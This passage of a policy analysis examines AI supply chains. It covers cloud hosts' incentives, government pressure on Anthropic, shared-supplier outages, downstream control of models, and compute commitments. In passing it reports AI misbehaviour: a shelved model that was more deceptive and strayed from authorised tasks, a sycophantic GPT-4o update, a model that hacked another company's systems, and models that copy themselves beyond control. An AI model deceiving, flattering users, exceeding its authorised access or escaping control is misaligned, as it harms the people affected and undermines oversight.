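Chip suppliers know even less about how customers use their products. Most of their existing duties come from export controls, which concern who receives the chips, and even that can be hard to establish. Hashim and colleagues report that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told Congress in December 2026 that he had not known Nvidia chips were being diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. Some members of Congress did not believe him. Once a supplier has delivered ordinary chips, it also has little power to stop a particular model from running on them.

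Hosts also have a financial interest in letting a model run. A cloud company that cut off Anthropic could lose rent and marketplace fees, and Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic could lose value. A disaster caused by Claude would hurt them too, so they have some reason to be careful. But they earn money from continued use every month, while a disaster is uncertain and would mostly harm other people. SpaceX could have the opposite incentive because it both hosts Anthropic and competes with it. If SpaceX could cut off Anthropic whenever it judged a model unsafe, it might use that power to help its own models.

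These problems weaken the case for asking hosts to judge safety, but not the case for giving them simpler tasks, such as those SB 1047 would have required. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify foreign customers and report those training very large models. The Biden administration left office without completing the rule.

### What happened when a customer pressed a developer

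The best-documented attempt to use a commercial relationship to change a developer's safety rules came from the US government. The Defense Department gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. In early 2026, it demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

On 27 February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, declared the company a supply-chain risk and said the military's contractors could no longer do business with it. Those contractors included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the ban threatened Anthropic's compute and much of its distribution. All three said they would keep offering Claude to customers for work unrelated to defence. In March, a federal judge in California temporarily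 blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related order.

Anthropic kept its two limits, and the government found another supplier. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within hours of the February announcement and said the agreement included similar restrictions. The government had used its leverage to try to weaken a developer's restrictions. This is a problem for the argument that leverage over developers would make AI safer, because what leverage achieves depends on what the company or government holding it wants.

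The government does not need to be a customer to use its legal powers. CSIS reports that in June 2026 the government used an export-control directive to block non-US citizens' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

### How far one fault can spread

Just before midnight in California on 19 October 2025, two automated processes at Amazon's cloud business interfered with each other and erased the internet address of a widely used database in Virginia. Amazon restored the address in under three hours, but other Amazon services that relied on the database had also failed, and full recovery took about 15 hours. The outage-tracking website Downdetector received more than 17 million reports about over 3,500 companies in at least 60 countries. Those affected included Snapchat, Signal, Lloyds Bank and the AI search company Perplexity.

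Four weeks later, a second outage hit competing AI products at once. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up about a fifth of all websites, had distributed a configuration file that was too large for its software. ChatGPT and Claude both became unavailable to many users, although different companies develop and host them. A regulator could have confirmed that the two developers used separate clouds and still missed that both products relied on Cloudflare.

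These outages support the claim that shared suppliers spread faults. Safety laws deal mainly with dangerous behaviour by models, so they would not have addressed the outages. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must involve a frontier model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing certain serious acts without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. An outage would not qualify even if it caused more than $1 billion of damage.

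Financial regulators treat continuity of service as a separate problem. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which took effect in January 2025, lets supervisors designate technology suppliers as critical to the financial system. They consider how many financial firms rely on a supplier, for which functions, and how easily those firms could replace it. The first list, published in November 2025, included 19 suppliers, among them the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

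Supervisors can demand documents from these suppliers, inspect their premises and recommend changes. A supplier that refuses to cooperate with an inspection can face daily fines of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for as long as six months. If a supplier ignores a recommendation, national authorities can, as a last resort, tell financial firms to stop using it. Britain has similar rules. Its Treasury names the critical suppliers, but had not named any by the time of the Amazon outage.

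Designating a provider as critical gives supervisors a reason to ask how many firms would fail together, which AI safety laws generally do not. Designation does not prevent failures, and a bank can't leave a cloud provider quickly because a supervisor is unhappy with it. The ECB warned in November 2026 that heavy reliance on a small group of outside providers was adding to operational risk for companies and public authorities. If many banks used one model to detect fraud, supervisors would have good reason to treat its developer as critical too.

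Faults that change a model's answers can be harder to notice than outages. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) gives the example of a hospital whose voice-to-text system adds to medical records, which a model then uses to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Bias in the voice-to-text system could lead to wrong sepsis predictions, and the companies involved might all be unable to find the cause.

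Anthropic had a milder problem of this kind in August and September 2025, when three bugs made some of Claude's answers worse. One came from the software that prepares programs to run on Google's TPUs. Another sent requests to the wrong servers. In its worst hour, that bug affected 16% of requests to one model on Anthropic's own service, but never more than 0.18% of requests to the same model on Amazon's marketplace. Separate hosts limited the damage, though running Claude on several kinds of chip also made the bugs harder to trace. Anthropic's regular tests missed the decline that users were reporting.

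### When a change upstream alters what users get

A safety rule for developers protects the public only if its effects last after other companies modify the model. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen et al., 2025) describes this problem mathematically, using a network in which each point is a model or dataset and arrows lead from it to the models that other companies build from it.

Suppose a model gives a hospital app a risk score from 0 to 100, and the app calls a nurse at 70 or above. If an update halves every score, the app's maker can get the same result by lowering the threshold to 35. If the update instead replaces scores above 50 with "high" and the rest with "low", 60 and 80 both become "high", and the maker can't restore the old behaviour from the new output.

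The paper calls the second situation dispersed control. Let h be the method that the app's maker uses, H all the methods available to it, and u the upstream model. If B is the app's resulting behaviour, dispersed control exists when there is some upstream change, from u to u′, for which

B(h′, u′) ≠ B(h, u) for every h′ in H

The full definition covers changes to several upstream models or datasets, up to a chosen number of steps away. It requires only that one such change exist, so a regulator would still have to check whether downstream companies can undo the change it wants.

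The answer depends heavily on H. A business that uses a closed model through an API can change its instructions to the model and filter the answers, but it can't retrain the model freely. If the developer trains the model to refuse to help with weapons, most of that protection should reach users. A business that downloads an open model can often remove the refusals with a little extra training. Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data may be harder to undo, because the business would have to find that material and train the model on it.

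The paper also found that when the developer of the original model made it satisfy one definition of fairness, companies that adapted it faced a different trade-off between performance and fairness, even when they used another definition. Upstream rules can therefore affect downstream products in ways regulators did not intend. It found that explanations of an AI system's decisions became less accurate as the chain of models grew longer and wider, so a law that requires only the last company to explain a decision may produce a poor explanation.

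These results support regulating developers of widely used models, but they do not extend to cloud hosts, because Hopkins and colleagues included only models and datasets and left compute for later work. A host's main intervention is also much cruder than a developer's, since cutting off compute stops harmful and harmless uses alike, while retraining can change one kind of answer.

### Do compute commitments hurry releases?

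Suppose a new model would earn $50 million a month and need $30 million of compute. If the developer pays only for what it uses, delaying the release by a month costs it $20 million. If it has already committed to paying for the compute, the delay costs $50 million, because the developer loses the sales and still owes the cloud company.

The commitment doesn't make delay more expensive if the developer can use the machines for research it would otherwise have paid $30 million to run elsewhere. Compute was scarce in late 2026, so most developers could probably find such a use. The pressure not to delay would be much stronger during a slump, when machines sat idle and investors wouldn't cover the bills. It would also be stronger if funding depended on revenue, as with the $30 billion that Google can tie to targets for Anthropic.

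So the incentive is plausible, but direct evidence that a compute commitment has brought forward a release is lacking. There is better evidence for other commercial pressure. In 2024, *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had limited safety tests of GPT-4o to about a week to meet a launch date. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had cut testing times for its models from months to days, and people familiar with the tests blamed competition. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient.

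A partner can also start using a model before the developer's safety process is finished. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *The New York Times* in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India before a joint safety board approved it. Microsoft first denied this and later confirmed it. The case involved Microsoft's product plans rather than a developer's difficulty paying for compute.

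OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence against the strongest version of the claim. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that the company had dropped its plan to release the model in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI made this decision while losing billions of dollars a quarter and owing hundreds of billions for future compute.

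OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the delay was short. In the meantime it kept earning money from its older models, and much of its promised spending was not yet due. The decision shows that large spending commitments do not always force a release. It is weak evidence of what a developer would do if it couldn't pay its next bill, or if the safety problem were smaller and easier to excuse.

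According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, asked the US government in a July 2026 statement to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to others, and cancelling every compute commitment would not change that.

Compute contracts could still make a slowdown required by law more expensive. The SAFE AI Act would let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow, or the inputs it uses to develop models, including compute. Unless its contracts excused it, a developer might have to pay for machines it could not legally use for training. It could use some of them to serve customers, but companies that owe large minimum payments would have a strong reason to oppose tight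 limits.

### The case for keeping duties on developers

Developers know how they trained a model, can test it before release, and can change how it behaves. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o so agreeable that it praised bad ideas and encouraged users' doubts and anger. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within four days and restored an earlier version. A cloud host could have switched the model off but not corrected its behavior.

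*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) notes that a developer offering a general-purpose model often also provides the computing infrastructure that customers use to adapt it. The developer may then be able to check customers' training data for signs of misuse that an ordinary cloud company would struggle to interpret. Rules for developers can therefore address some risks that begin with their customers.

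There is also a political reason. CSIS found that the more demanding state proposals had failed, while lighter rules based on companies' existing practices had become law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. If lawmakers also made hosts responsible for judging models, developers and hosts might each leave the difficult decisions to the other.

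Developer duties work poorly in a few important cases. A developer can't recall an open model that others have downloaded. It may also lose control of a closed model if someone steals it or if the model copies itself to other machines. By June 2026, few state bills still required a shutdown mechanism. The idea returned in Congress the next month, after an OpenAI model hacked another company's systems. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models.

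An order to shut down a model is useful only if someone can carry it out. If the developer refused or had lost control, the authorities would have to go to the companies whose machines were running the model. Those hosts would need to know which customers were using large amounts of compute and whom to contact in an emergency. They would also need to know how to stop the right machines without disconnecting other customers, such as a hospital, but they would not have to decide whether a model was safe.

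Hosts' records could also help regulators check what developers tell them. When California's Department of Technology recommends new thresholds each year, SB 53 requires it to consider whether outsiders could verify that a model is covered. A developer's cloud bills would show whether it had rented enough compute to pass the threshold, though they would not settle whether the model is covered.
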